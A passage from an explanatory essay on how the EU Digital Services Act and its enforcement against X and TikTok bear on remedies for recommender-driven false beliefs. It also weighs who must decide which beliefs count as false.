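The European Union's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, affects several of these remedies. Article 27 requires platforms to explain the main criteria behind their recommendations in their terms and conditions. Article 38 requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer a version of each recommender system that doesn't rely on profiling. Article 40 gives researchers access to data from these larger platforms to study risks to society.

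A user who reads an explanation of the criteria learns that engagement affects her feed, but not how strongly the filter favours one side of a particular question, which she would need to know to correct for it. An option without profiling is often a chronological feed, which wouldn't show her source B unless she followed it. In the experiment on X, switching to such a feed didn't reverse the opinions of people used to the algorithm. Giving researchers access to data may help more in the long run, because they could compare the posts available on a subject with the posts people saw.

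Enforcement has been slow. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. The Commission did not directly challenge an engagement-based recommender until 6 November 2026, according to Martin (2026) in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*. It preliminarily found that TikTok's "For You" feed draws users into repeated videos about sadness, self-harm and body image, and that TikTok had failed to analyse the risks properly or protect against them. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* calls this pattern of repeated videos the "rabbit hole effect".

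The finding is preliminary. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), a 3 December notice about scam advertisements, describes the procedure. The company may inspect the evidence and reply in writing, and the Commission consults a board of national regulators. If the Commission confirms its view, it can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

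The TikTok case concerns the harm of seeing too much of one thing. TikTok could break up its runs of sad videos without changing its users' false beliefs.

### Who decides which beliefs are false

One objection to any plan to correct beliefs is that someone has to decide which beliefs need correcting, and platforms and governments have their own interests and make mistakes. This objection applies much more to some remedies than to others.

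| Remedy | What someone has to decide |
|---|---|
| Show every source from time to time | Which sources to include |
| Publish readers' ratings | Whose ratings to count |
| Favour posts that opposing groups approve of | Which groups to compare |
| Label or demote a claim | Whether the claim is false |

The first remedy works the same way whether B is useful 70% of the time or 40%, so nobody needs to know in advance which is true. The user discovers her mistake if the figure is 70% and confirms that she was right if it is 40%.

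This neutrality can lose the user more than she gains. Suppose her belief correctly describes the range of sources that make a poor first impression, and she reads ten items from each. She loses an average of 0.2 per item, or 2 per source. Even if ten items revealed each source's exact rate, she would gain only about 0.02 a round afterward, so she would need about 100 rounds to recover the loss. Trying everything therefore makes sense for sources she might use for years, but is wasteful for a subject she will look at only twice.

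Demoting a claim is faster and burdens the user less, if the claim is false. If it is true, whoever demoted it may never find out. Fudenberg and Levine describe a policymaker who keeps inflation high because they wrongly believe that lowering it would raise unemployment. The policymaker never discovers the mistake because inflation never falls. A moderator who removes everything from a source they consider worthless is in the same position. Labeling a post is safer in this respect than removing it, because people can still read the post and point out if the label is wrong.

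However, wider evidence isn't always enough. The user can find out whether B is useful to her by reading it, but she can't find out whether the flu vaccine gives people flu by reading more posts about it, because some people will fall ill by coincidence after a vaccination and post about it. An even mix of posts for and against the claim would suggest that the question was open. To learn the answer, she needs the results of controlled trials, and unless she can assess those herself, she has to trust someone who can.
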